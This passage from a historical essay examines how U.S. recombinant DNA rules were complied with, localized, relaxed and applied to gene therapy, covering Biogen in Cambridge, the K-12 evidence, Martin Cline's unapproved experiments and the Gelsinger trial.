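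Many RAC members disliked this arrangement. In May 1979 the committee had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to make the guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH money, but Califano went ahead with the voluntary version. At a meeting in June 1980 Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds". She objected that the committee was giving companies its approval without any authority over them, so the public got neither the protection of regulation nor the benefits of leaving firms alone. Fredrickson said at the same meeting that the NIH must avoid becoming a regulator. The agency's job was to promote research, which gave him a reason for this view but also made the NIH unlikely to pursue a careless company.

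In 1984 the staff of a House subcommittee urged the RAC to stop reviewing projects that received no NIH funds. *Regulation for the Deliberate Release of Biotechnology Products* (Howland, 1987) describes how the government decided in 1986 to divide responsibility for biotechnology products among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture, which would use laws they already administered. The NIH would still review voluntary submissions, but only those outside every other agency's authority. The guidelines printed in the Federal Register (1994) still had a section on voluntary compliance.

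### What companies gained by complying

The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any company had broken the guidelines. It explained this mostly by self-interest, starting with the fear of lawsuits. If an engineered organism injured someone, a court would have no established standard of care and would look first to the guidelines. It would almost certainly find a firm negligent for ignoring them if the victim could prove the rest of the case. Compliant firms might still lose, because courts had sometimes ruled that an entire industry's customary practice was too lax.

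A victim would struggle to prove where a microbe came from. Engineering could make this harder or easier, since an escaped bacterium might leave no trail or might be so unusual that only one company could have made it. In 1980 a California court ruled that women whose mothers had taken a drug suspected of causing cancer in daughters could sue its manufacturers without showing which of them had made the pills. Each manufacturer would pay according to its market share. If other courts adopted that reasoning, firms working with the same organism could not escape liability by blaming one another. Even so, lawsuits would not deter a firm if the harm was mild and widely spread, or if it expected to gain more from cutting corners than it would pay in damages.

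Companies also feared that Congress would return to the subject, which explains some of their behaviour but probably not all of it. The bills had stalled more than a year before the RAC reviewed its first company application. In January 1980, Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced another bill, which would have made companies notify the government of their work. Congress took no action on it, yet firms kept registering their committees. The FDA may have given drug companies a more immediate reason to follow the rules. Its power to demand compliance was doubtful, but a company that needed its approval to sell insulin had little to gain from challenging that power.

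Complying was also fairly cheap. Drug manufacturers already had to keep contamination out of their products, and the precautions the NIH recommended for large volumes resembled what they did anyway. Because the public debate came before most of the investment, companies could design their plants around the rules instead of rebuilding them later.

The companies' good behaviour would be weak evidence that caution survives commerce if complying had been no burden. The guidelines did impose some burdens, though the evidence is scanty. American researchers could not clone the hepatitis B virus for a time, which gave two European groups a head start of about a year. Some drug companies lost time building better containment, and others complained that they needed a new approval every time they scaled up the same project. These were real sacrifices in a race for patents, but much smaller than giving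 up a product.

### Breaches nobody reported

By 1981 the NIH knew of three violations of the guidelines, none of which had threatened anyone's health. There was no evidence of violations by companies, so academics had presumably committed all three. Companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily, therefore appeared to have complied better than academics, who could lose their grants for violations.

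But academic breaches were easier to discover. In the third case, which the NIH was still investigating, the scientist's graduate students appear to have been the first to raise questions. Outsiders could also read the minutes of a university's biosafety committee. A company's neighbours and competitors had much less information, and inspectors rarely came. The Office of Technology Assessment drew no firm conclusion even about the universities, because a short list of violations could mean either that people were obeying the rules or that breaches were going undetected.

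The agency worried most about companies that had not yet entered the field. Unlike the early firms, they would not remember a time when legislation had seemed inevitable, and because they started behind, they might be tempted to take shortcuts.

An incident in the mid-1980s shows that this kind of temptation was real, although it involved a different set of rules. The EPA had given Advanced Genetic Sciences permission to test frost-inhibiting bacteria outdoors, then discovered that the company's scientists had already tried the bacteria under the bark of trees on a rooftop. The EPA revoked the permission and the company paid a fine, but it later regained approval and ran the test. The EPA could act because pesticide law required a permit and authorized a penalty. If the company had broken only the NIH's voluntary rules, it could not have been punished in either way. Howland reports a wide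 belief that most institutions followed the NIH rules voluntarily, but a voluntary scheme could produce little evidence beyond that belief.

### The citizens of Cambridge

Local governments, unlike the NIH, could regulate a laboratory as a threat to public health regardless of who funded it. Ann Arbor, Michigan, was the first to try regulating recombinant DNA, but Cambridge made local regulation famous.

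In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, read a newspaper article about Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for P3 work, the second-highest level of containment. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he also represented a crowded industrial district whose residents had long lived with hazards created by others, and he asked why anyone would do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The city council stopped P3 and P4 work for three months, later extended the ban by four months, and appointed a board of citizens to study the question.

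The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a physician and a former mayor who sold heating oil. By Talbot's account, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and, like a jury, asked whether the work was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". In January 1977 they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with some additions.

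The council put this into law in February. The ordinance banned P4 work, required strict compliance with the guidelines and set up a city biohazards committee to oversee the universities' own. David Baltimore, the MIT virologist who had opened the Asilomar meeting, complained to his provost that the city prohibited research that the NIH allowed. Cambridge had made the scientists' self-restraint binding and, in some respects, stricter. Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Princeton in New Jersey, and the states of New York and Maryland also made the guidelines compulsory.

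### Why Biogen chose the strict city

An international group of scientists started Biogen in Geneva in 1978, and in January 1980 the company began looking for an American laboratory. An investor warned that Cambridge's committee would limit the company's activities in the city and suggested neighbouring towns. Biogen's scientific advisers replied that the laboratory had to be close to Harvard or MIT.

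Company papers that Scheffler examined show that Biogen looked for sites outside Cambridge. It found no suitable building in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in Malden raised concerns about the work. Biogen's vice president for finance acknowledged that Cambridge had stricter rules than the rest of the country, but he preferred the city because the dispute there was over, whereas "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities".

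By then the city's rules hardly existed. The biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could no longer function. When Biogen wrote to the city, officials discovered that an ordinance passed in 1978 had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance. Biogen could have tried to exploit the gap, but it negotiated a new ordinance with the city.

In the talks, Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before it reached the drains, because some of the sewer pipes near the site were wooden, more than a century old and known to leak into basements. It also accepted inspections, health checks for workers and fees to pay for them. It objected only to needing a new permit every year, because the city could then shut down a laboratory that had cost millions by refusing one. The council replaced the yearly permit with a yearly inspection and passed the ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with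 Vellucci against.

An accident soon tested the arrangement. On June 4, 1982, while Biogen was seeking permission for a pilot plant, a technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company insisted the bacteria were harmless, but its president still had to collect water samples from nearby sewers and answer pointed questions from city officials. The city let the company expand anyway, and the pilot plant opened the following year. Biogen had to account for its mistake in public, which the federal scheme could not have required.

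### The town without rules

The Genetics Institute, founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, took the opposite approach. In late 1980 it chose a former silversmith's building in Somerville. The city had passed no rules because it had no university laboratories doing recombinant DNA research. The company told the city that "left wing radicals" and publicity-seeking conservatives had created the early fears. Ptashne said he would swallow anything his laboratory made.

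About 200 residents came to discuss the plan early in 1981. One alderman asked how they were supposed to feel about work that had frightened scientists only five years before. The aldermen refused to issue a permit and seemed ready to consider banning the research, so the company gave up the site.

It turned next to Boston, which had no rules either, and arranged to lease space from a hospital. Residents of the adjoining neighbourhood were well organized after years of fighting a diesel power plant that local hospitals and laboratories wanted. Hundreds of people attended hearings on the laboratory. The city eventually adopted rules much like Cambridge's, and the company opened its laboratory, but it had no room there to expand into manufacturing. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge. The chief executive recalled that Vellucci privately warned him before the hearing, "I'm going to roast you", even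 though Vellucci by then wanted the jobs and tax revenue.

Scheffler concludes that Boston-area firms came to value local regulation because it was stable. But they may only have tolerated the rules to be near Harvard and MIT, and Biogen's papers support both explanations. The Genetics Institute is better evidence for Scheffler, because it could not settle in Somerville even though its site there was also close to Harvard. However, the company did not want regulation at first. It tried Somerville, which had no rules, and learned that residents who had never debated recombinant DNA could be harder to satisfy than those of a city that had.

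California firms looked for lenient places to locate and found them. A former lawyer for Genentech recalled that the company settled in industrial South San Francisco because people were marching in Berkeley and chanting "we shall not be cloned". Cetus, which was based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville to get ahead of any rules in Berkeley. When Emeryville passed rules as well, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them.

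Companies that avoided strict towns seem to have bypassed local rules, since they did the same work elsewhere, but they did not necessarily avoid all oversight. Companies voluntarily sought NIH approval for products including somatostatin and insulin, which Genentech had pioneered. Firms on the two coasts seem to have worried less about the rules than about a town stopping them after they had built something. To reduce that risk, firms in the Boston area settled where the local debate had ended, while those around San Francisco settled where it had not begun.

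### Lenders who wanted proof

New biotechnology firms had trouble paying for buildings. Their shareholders wanted to finance scientists rather than construction. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and was hard to convert to another use. The firms therefore needed bank loans, but they had no profits, and banks did not count possible discoveries as assets. A finance chief at Vertex, a Cambridge firm, complained that banks would lend to a pizzeria with positive cash flow.

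A bank that did lend had to worry that angry neighbours might stop the project halfway and leave the bank with an empty, highly specialized building. Lenders, like landlords, therefore wanted proof that a firm had passed the city's review. This gave firms a reason to comply even if no one would catch them breaking the rules, because without that proof they might never open.

The lenders wanted assurance that the project would not be delayed, and a permit gave them that whether or not the precautions behind it were the right ones. Cambridge and other towns had written the NIH guidelines into their ordinances, so a firm had to accept the scientists' rules to get a permit, and the banks ended up enforcing rules that the NIH could not.

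Deadlines made the permit even more valuable. In December 1985 Repligen, a company with ties to MIT, asked the city committee to certify its new laboratory by January 23, the date promised in its business plan. The committee scheduled the final inspection for January 21.

The industry's own association, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, then began to spread the rules. By the early 1990s it was offering towns a model ordinance that resembled Cambridge's and left decisions to the local board of health rather than public hearings. This suited companies, which wanted predictable approval and fewer angry meetings, but gave residents less say than Vellucci had once demanded. In 2009 the council started rating towns from bronze to platinum on their readiness for biotechnology, and the clearest way to reach platinum was to copy the Cambridge ordinance. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston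 area had their own rules on recombinant DNA, most of them adopted after scientists had largely stopped worrying about it.

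## Were the recombinant DNA rules relaxed because of evidence or because of industry?

The NIH loosened its Guidelines while companies were volunteering to follow them. It issued five new versions between December 1978 and April 1982. In the same period, Biogen settled in Cambridge and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent organisms they had engineered. The changes eroded the rules if industry drove them, but not if scientists were revising the rules in response to new evidence.

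Much of the argument concerns one bacterium. *E. coli* K-12 came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s, and laboratories around the world had adopted it since. Roughly 80 percent of recombinant DNA experiments used it. By the accounts of Johnson and the Office of Technology Assessment, the NIH made these changes:

| Date | What the NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment for a range of experiments, stopped reviewing most of them before they began, and set up a procedure for amending the rules |
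| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for some K-12 experiments and let many researchers who used K-12 report only to their local biosafety committee |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment for other host cells and stopped registering about 97 percent of permitted experiments |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money, but required advance review only for certain experiments |

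Under the 1976 rules, a local committee and an NIH office had to review every permitted experiment before it started. By early 1981 scientists could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment. In relaxing the rules, the NIH gave up a useful check, because expert reviewers sometimes noticed what applicants had left out. For example, one application to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin.

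### What scientists learned about K-12

Specialists in gut bacteria met in Bethesda, Maryland, on August 31, 1976. The following June, 45 experts in microbiology and infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* does not flourish in the human gut and did not become harmful even when researchers gave it genes known to make other bacteria dangerous. They also concluded that nobody had shown the permitted plasmids spreading from K-12 to other *E. coli* in the gut.

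This evidence answered the fear that K-12 would start an epidemic better than the fear that it would pass its genes to other bacteria. Peterson notes that even scientists who thought K-12 could not colonize people worried that it might transfer a plasmid to a hardier wild strain before it died. Nobody had shown this happening, but that was reassuring only if researchers had looked hard for it.

Virologists discussed tumour viruses at Ascot, England, in January 1978 and judged that a virus was probably less dangerous as recombinant DNA inside a bacterium than on its own. Critics replied that the bacterium gave the virus a new way to spread, but there was no evidence that viruses could readily escape from bacteria and cause infection.

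Researchers tested this with polyoma, the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) measured the effects of the viral DNA without a bacterium. When injected into mice, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting them than the whole virus, but 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms was still typically enough to infect an animal. Mice that ate microgram amounts, around a thousand times as much or more, did not become infected.

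The same team also put polyoma DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to test animals, which developed no tumours. Because even a tiny amount of free polyoma DNA could infect a mouse, a small leak into the tissues should have shown up.

But the bacteria had not made the DNA harmless. For *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, researchers grew plasmids carrying the whole viral genome in a weakened *E. coli*, extracted them and applied them to rat cells in culture. The DNA still efficiently transformed the cells, making them behave like cancer cells. The animals were safe because K-12 did not deliver the DNA to their cells, but a microbe that invades tissue might. Some scientists also suspected "something special" about polyoma. At one RAC meeting somebody proposed testing several more viruses, but there was no agreement on how many would be enough.

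A plant experiment supported the same conclusion. Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977), in *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, found that a plasmid carrying the virus's DNA did not infect test plants. Charles Thomas, the Harvard biologist who thought the dangers were imaginary, was a co-author, but that is no reason to doubt the result.

Biologists studying genes for other purposes found that animal and plant genes differ in structure from bacterial genes, so a bacterium is unlikely to make an animal protein by accident. This weakened the case against "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cloned random fragments of an organism's DNA. It gave no reassurance about products like Genentech's insulin, because the company had designed the insulin gene to work in bacteria.

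At a workshop in Pasadena in April 1980, scientists estimated how much extra insulin a person would receive if engineered K-12 escaped and replaced all the *E. coli* in their gut, which make up about 1 percent of the bacteria there. They assumed that 30 percent of the protein these bacteria made was the precursor of insulin, and that the body absorbed all of it. The person would then receive 0.6 extra units a day, on top of the 25 to 30 units that the body makes.

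Every assumption except the 1 percent figure was deliberately far-fetched, which makes the result convincing for K-12, but the result depends on the host. With otherwise the same assumptions, a species that made up half the gut's bacteria would supply 30 units, as much as the body itself. That would still be very unlikely, because the gut absorbs proteins poorly, but the amount would no longer be negligible. The calculation also left out the possibility that the immune system would attack the foreign protein and the patient's own bacteria.

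### Wright's case

The University of Michigan historian Susan Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that the controversy ended through "the exertion of social interests", including those of governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists, and not because findings like these had resolved the technical problems. In *Molecular Politics*, a longer history of American and British policy, she points out that considerable uncertainty lasted throughout the period, so the science alone could not determine the right rules. She traces part of the problem to Asilomar, where the organizers treated the hazards as a technical question for biomedical researchers to answer.

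The industry did have access to the officials. Wright cites a November 1976 *Washington Post* report that drug companies wanted the rules changed. She also cites minutes of a meeting between the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association and a committee of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare on October 13, 1978, ten weeks before the first loosening. The association met the department's chief lawyer on May 25, 1979, two days after the end of the meeting at which the RAC voted, in vain, to make the guidelines binding on companies.

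That sequence makes it plausible that lobbying helped to keep the rules voluntary for companies. It is weaker evidence that lobbying helped to lower the containment requirements, because universities, which had to follow the rules, gained at least as much from lower containment as companies, which were not bound by them.

Wright also thinks politics shaped the scientific consensus itself, and titled a 1986 article "Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?" The handling of the Falmouth conclusions gives her some support. Sherwood Gorbach, who edited the meeting's papers, wrote to Fredrickson on July 14, 1977, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The papers came out in 1978, so newspaper readers were reassured months before most scientists could check the basis for it.

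Paul Berg's correspondence shows how carefully scientists chose their public words. In September 1977, Berg (1977) sent the virologist Daniel Nathans, who had signed the 1974 letter with him, four drafts of a new letter opposing legislation. Three began the same way but ended differently. After reactions from the biochemist Arthur Kornberg, Berg had written the fourth to be shorter, less ponderous and "perhaps, more positive". A later version, *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, described "virtually unanimous agreement" among experts that K-12 could neither colonize normal intestines nor become infectious by acquiring a bit of foreign DNA. It did not mention whether K-12 could pass its plasmids to other bacteria, the point on which Falmouth had offered the least.

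This was selective, though hardly sinister in a short letter meant to persuade Congress. Berg did include one important qualification, that engineered organisms compete poorly with natural ones "in the absence of a selection" in their favour. Taking an antibiotic could provide such a selection for a bacterium whose plasmid carried resistance to it. Berg openly argued that a law would create a costly bureaucracy and hold back basic research. He also pointed to the medical proteins now within reach, so commercial promise was part of his case, but he was mainly defending academic science.

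### Fredrickson, Berg and the harm that never came

Berg counted more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA since 1974 and found no sign of harm to people or the environment. When nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the highest rate of harm that remains plausible is about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 250 studies that is 1.2 percent, which would be alarming if the harm were an epidemic. For 100,000 experiments, Rich's later lower estimate, it is 3 in 100,000.

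Even the larger number depends on somebody noticing the harm. A cancer that took 20 years to develop would not have appeared by 1978, and thousands of similar experiments with K-12 are little evidence about a rare experiment with something else. Still, the record kept growing, and scientists who had expected infections among laboratory workers had reason to reconsider.

Fredrickson adds in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to discover the real risks, because they severely limited the experiments that might have measured them. This partly explains why the NIH did not publish a plan for a formal risk-assessment programme until April 1979, four months after it had first relaxed the rules, which is awkward for his side. Until then it had relied on contract experiments, other people's results and conferences.

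LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, writes in the memoir's foreword that the main fault of the 1976 rules may have been the lack of a clear process for changing them. Proposals to loosen them therefore looked like violations. He estimates that Asilomar and the RAC delayed research by two or three years at most. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had demanded at Asilomar to know what had changed in six months, was complaining that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulator.

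### Comparing the dates

The RAC met to consider revisions in May 1977, a month before the Falmouth meeting, so its members were already inclined to make changes. It met again on June 22, the day after Falmouth closed. But the NIH did not issue looser rules until December 1978, after the Ascot meeting. The polyoma results were published in 1979, so they cannot have justified the December 1978 rules unless committee members heard them privately. They were available for the January 1980 changes to the rules on K-12 work. The insulin calculation came a year before the K-12 exemption of July 1981.

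The evidence on E. coli K-12 mostly came before the rules were relaxed, and they were relaxed most for K-12, the organism scientists had studied most. Specialists in epidemiology and public health, who had less to gain from cloning than molecular biologists did, broadly agreed that the imagined catastrophes were highly unlikely. The K-12 changes look like a response to evidence, though the scientists who argued for them left out some of the doubts.

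The November 1980 version of the rules is harder to defend. It lowered containment for other host cells, and findings about K-12, a feeble strain of gut bacterium, do not automatically apply to them. Infectious disease experts argued that a microbe needs many traits working together to cause disease, and that one inserted piece of DNA is unlikely to supply them. That is a good reason to expect little danger, but it is weaker evidence than the direct tests scientists had done on K-12. By ending federal registration of most experiments at the same time, the NIH also gave up a way to check whether the danger was small.

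### The Asilomar organizers who wanted voluntary rules

Academics made the boldest attempt to weaken the rules. In April 1981 the RAC discussed a proposal by Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, to make the guidelines a voluntary code of laboratory practice. It would have cut containment for most experiments and abolished all penalties, but kept some experiments forbidden. Other Asilomar organizers also supported a voluntary code and abolishing the RAC, the committee they had called for in 1974.

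The RAC appointed a working group, which opposed making the rules voluntary. Baltimore returned in September with a compromise. The committee modified it and in December published a version that still made the guidelines voluntary and replaced the remaining prohibitions with warnings against cloning genes for toxins or new drug resistance. Three days later the NIH published an alternative from the working group's chair, Susan Gottesman. Her version kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required advance review of certain experiments. On February 8, 1982, the RAC voted 17 to 3 for her version, and the NIH adopted it in April.

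Baltimore and Campbell's plan would have freed mostly universities, since companies had no mandatory rules to escape. The episode therefore counts against the simple explanation that scientists gave in to pressure from companies, but it does not show that companies lacked influence. They had little reason to want the committee abolished, because it was respected and its approval could help them in court and with local officials.

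Scientists and industry were also not clearly separate by 1981. Boyer had founded Genentech and Ptashne the Genetics Institute, and *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) describes industrial money flowing into university research and creating many new alliances. A professor who asked for looser rules might, like Goodman at UCSF, have had both academic and commercial motives.

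Politics also helped preserve the rules. Fredrickson and the RAC's new chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, wanted to relax them further but keep the committee, partly because it reassured the public and politicians. They succeeded, and the Federal Register (1995) was still publishing proposed amendments to the guidelines.

### What Britain adds

Other industrialized countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, according to Walters. One would expect this whether the evidence was persuading scientists everywhere or governments feared losing an industry to their neighbours. Countries were also not deciding independently. Russell, who studied 32 of them, found that many borrowed and adapted American or British safeguards, and that scientists, who were well organized internationally, kept the greatest say.

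Britain is the most useful comparison because its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group gave a vote to trade union representatives of laboratory workers, who faced the risks. The American committees had no such representatives. Policy in the two countries differed between 1976 and 1978. According to Wright, pressure to deregulate and fear of foreign competition then overcame the unions' reservations, and British policy moved back into line with American policy.

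In Wright's account, the K-12 results did not persuade British union members, and others overrode them. Their agreement would have strongly supported Fredrickson and Berg, because the union members had no patents to protect. Their doubts may have been mistaken, and both sides had access to the Falmouth findings by then. But the British case makes it difficult to attribute the whole timetable to the evidence.

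### Rules for the outdoors

The strictest rules lasted longest for organisms that researchers wanted to release into the environment. The 1976 guidelines banned releases, and the 1978 version let the NIH director grant exceptions on the RAC's advice. According to the National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, the NIH approved tests of maize from Stanford and of tomato and tobacco plants from Cornell, but neither university carried them out.

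In September 1982 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked to test "ice-minus" bacteria. Some bacteria that live on plants help ice form, which damages crops in a frost. The researchers had deleted the DNA responsible and hoped the altered bacteria would protect the plants. The RAC asked for a revised proposal and approved the test seven months after the original request.

The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group critical of biotechnology, sued. In 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the RAC had not adequately considered its effects on the environment, and barred the NIH from approving other releases. An appeals court lifted the wider ban in 1985 but kept the one on ice-minus until the NIH completed a proper environmental review. In June 1986 the White House's Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology divided responsibility for products among the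 FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture. A limit that scientists had proposed was now binding where the agencies' existing laws required a permit.

If commercial pressure had been enough to remove the rules, the restrictions on field releases should have gone too, since farmers were an obvious market and Advanced Genetic Sciences was eager to sell to them. There was a scientific reason to treat field releases differently. K-12 is reassuring because it survives badly outside the laboratory, but an organism meant to protect a crop has to survive in the field. None of the evidence from Falmouth, Ascot or the polyoma tests applied to such an organism.

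However, scientific doubt alone would not have kept the restriction in place. The RAC had been ready to allow the ice-minus test, and only a lawsuit delayed it. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences paper found no evidence that releasing engineered organisms posed unique hazards, but in 1988 Congress's General Accounting Office warned that ecological disruption, though unlikely, might be extremely severe. The agencies that had taken charge kept judging proposals case by case, and by 1989 they had allowed more than 50 releases, most of them small field tests that they considered low in risk.

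## Did caution last when gene technology reached patients and embryos?

Scientists wrote the recombinant DNA rules to protect laboratory workers and neighbours from accidental exposure. Doctors who put engineered DNA into patients expose them deliberately, and by 1980 both the NIH Guidelines and the American federal regulations on research with human subjects covered such experiments. That July, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke both sets of rules.

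Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy for thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. By Cook-Deegan's account, he took blood-forming cells from each patient and mixed them with DNA carrying a haemoglobin gene. He then irradiated part of the patient's bone marrow to make room for the cells and returned them.

Fourteen months earlier he had asked UCLA's committee on human subjects to approve a similar treatment. At first he resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors, and the university let him reject direct rivals as reviewers. All four experts it consulted thought the experiment was premature. The committee turned him down the day after he finished treating the girl in Italy.

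To get around the recombinant DNA rules, Cline had also promised to cut the DNA into fragments before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and UCLA's biosafety committee would have no say. Cook-Deegan thinks this would have made the treatment less likely to work and perhaps more dangerous. But Cline did not have the equipment to cut the DNA. He used it whole and told neither the patients nor the Israeli reviewers, who had asked UCLA and the NIH whether the Guidelines applied. In a grant application dated June 27, two weeks before he treated the first patient, he had written that human treatment "must await the results" of his experiments on mice.

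An ethicist at the NIH heard rumours and telephoned Cline, who denied everything, but the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October 1980. The NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)*. He needed the agency's advance approval for any further work with patients or recombinant DNA, and reviewers of his future applications would see the report on his conduct. He also resigned as head of his department.

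Cline appealed, arguing that his experiments had put nobody in danger and that DNA not covered by the Guidelines would have had much the same biological effect. The board replied that claiming safety after the fact did not address the concern that unreviewed experiments might be dangerous. UCSF's insulin researchers had escaped any penalty three years earlier, but the NIH was evidently willing to punish a breach that involved patients and deliberate deception.

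No company had a stake in Cline's experiment. He said he had acted for his patients, but he had lied to them about the DNA, and a drug treatment already in testing later helped both live for more than a decade. Cook-Deegan thinks scientific priority and fame were the more likely motives.

### Reviewing each trial in public

A month before Cline's experiments, leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations had written to President Jimmy Carter that no government body was adequately overseeing genetic engineering. The President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine took up the complaint. Its report, *Splicing Life* (1982), concluded that most planned treatments resembled other new therapies, but that changes patients would pass on to their children needed especially close scrutiny. It recommended a broader version of the RAC, independent of the NIH, because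 the NIH was the main funder of the research it oversaw.

The committee stayed at the NIH but became broader. In 1984 it set up a working group under LeRoy Walters, which drew up more than a hundred questions for anyone proposing to put genes into patients. From 1990, when the NIH approved its first gene therapy trial, the committee discussed each proposal in open session and advised the NIH director whether to allow it. By 1995 it had recommended approving 113.

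Cook-Deegan argues that review by the RAC worked better than local review. Researchers in a fashionable field brought their universities money and publicity, which made it hard for a local committee to refuse them, as UCLA's experience suggests. The RAC could call on the best experts in the country, exclude direct competitors and let reporters listen. But institutions without NIH money were still exempt from its review.

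The committee also announced that it would "not at present entertain" proposals for germ-line changes, meaning heritable changes to eggs, sperm or early embryos. In 1985 a campaigning group asked for an outright ban, but the committee kept its wording, which left it free to change its mind.

### How the committee lost its veto

The FDA also had to authorize each trial, and it had legal powers that the NIH lacked. In 1995 the NIH stopped requiring RAC approval for trials that raised no new issues. In July 1996 its director, Harold Varmus, proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval to the FDA. He argued that the two reviews duplicated each other and that people mistook the NIH's safety approval for a scientific endorsement, even when trials were badly designed.

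In the public comments summarized in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), 23 commenters supported ending the committee's power of approval and 24 opposed it. Commenters from industry favoured ending it by 11 to none, academics split seven to seven, and all six patient and consumer groups that took a position wanted to keep it. Abolishing the committee altogether was much less popular, and even in industry four of the 12 commenters objected. Varmus kept a smaller RAC to discuss novel trials without approving them, and its veto ended in 1997.

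Industry got the rule changes it asked for, but the NIH also had its own reasons for making them, and six years of trials seemed to show that gene transfer was reasonably safe. That evidence could support revising the rules only if researchers had been reporting the harm they saw.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

James Wilson ran the Institute for Human Gene Therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. He and two colleagues planned a trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a rare inherited disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. They would infuse patients with a disabled cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene. The trial was meant to find a safe dose, so the volunteers could not expect to benefit. The researchers chose adults with mild disease because parents of dying newborns could hardly give free consent.

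In December 1995 the RAC, which still had its veto, approved the plan by 12 votes to one with four abstentions. Some members disliked exposing fairly healthy people to the risk and infusing the virus directly into the liver, so the researchers agreed to infuse it into the general circulation instead. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that they later returned to infusing it into the liver at the FDA's request, and that nobody told the RAC.

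Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, controlled his illness with diet and drugs. On September 13, 1999, he became the eighteenth volunteer and the second to receive the highest dose. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, his organs failed, and he died four days later. A 19-year-old woman who had received the same dose had only a fever and temporarily abnormal blood tests. The researchers never established why Gelsinger's reaction was so different.

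Investigators then found that Wilson's team had repeatedly departed from its own plan. In a formal notice, the FDA (2002) listed violations that included these:

| What the researchers had agreed | What they did |
|---|---|
| To halt the study if any patient had a serious ("Grade III") reaction | Continued after two patients had Grade III liver reactions |
| To treat men, whose condition could be more fragile, only third in each dose group | Treated Gelsinger second |
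| To admit only patients with blood ammonia below 70 micromoles per litre | Admitted a man who had 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before |
| To report harm to the university's ethics committee | Wrote in August 1999 that there had been no serious adverse effects |

Stopping the trial, as its plan required, might have kept Gelsinger from receiving the virus, though the pause could have been short. After one of the liver reactions, the FDA had asked the researchers only to treat one more patient at the same dose.

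The consent form was also incomplete. The draft that the RAC read mentioned that monkeys had died after receiving a much higher dose of an earlier version of the virus, but the form that Gelsinger signed did not.

In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009), Wilson accepted full responsibility and called the lapses inexcusable. He conceded that some of the government's allegations had merit but maintained that nobody had meant to withhold information.

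### Money or ambition at Pennsylvania?

Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company that held the rights to market his discoveries, in 1992. By 1999 it was giving his institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his family owned 30 percent of the company, and the university owned 3.2 percent. When another firm agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson's share was worth about $13.5 million on paper, although the buyer's stock later collapsed.

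In 1995 the university's committee on conflicts of interest asked how Wilson could make impartial decisions about a problem whose solution would enrich him. The draft minutes of one meeting also included a question about the university's liability if a patient died, but the final version omitted it. The committee allowed the arrangement but took away the voting rights on Wilson's shares and barred him from Genovo's scientific board. The volunteers' consent form stated in one sentence that he, the company and the university had a financial interest in success, but gave no amounts. Such a disclosure was unusual at the time.

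No published evidence connects a particular violation to Genovo in the way that Goodman's notes connected UCSF's unapproved plasmid to a hoped-for patent. In *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010) examined internal university papers that implied an even larger stake, $28.5 million to $33 million. But she warned that a conflict of interest does not prove an effect on judgment, and that such proof will rarely exist unless the researcher confesses. James Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision.

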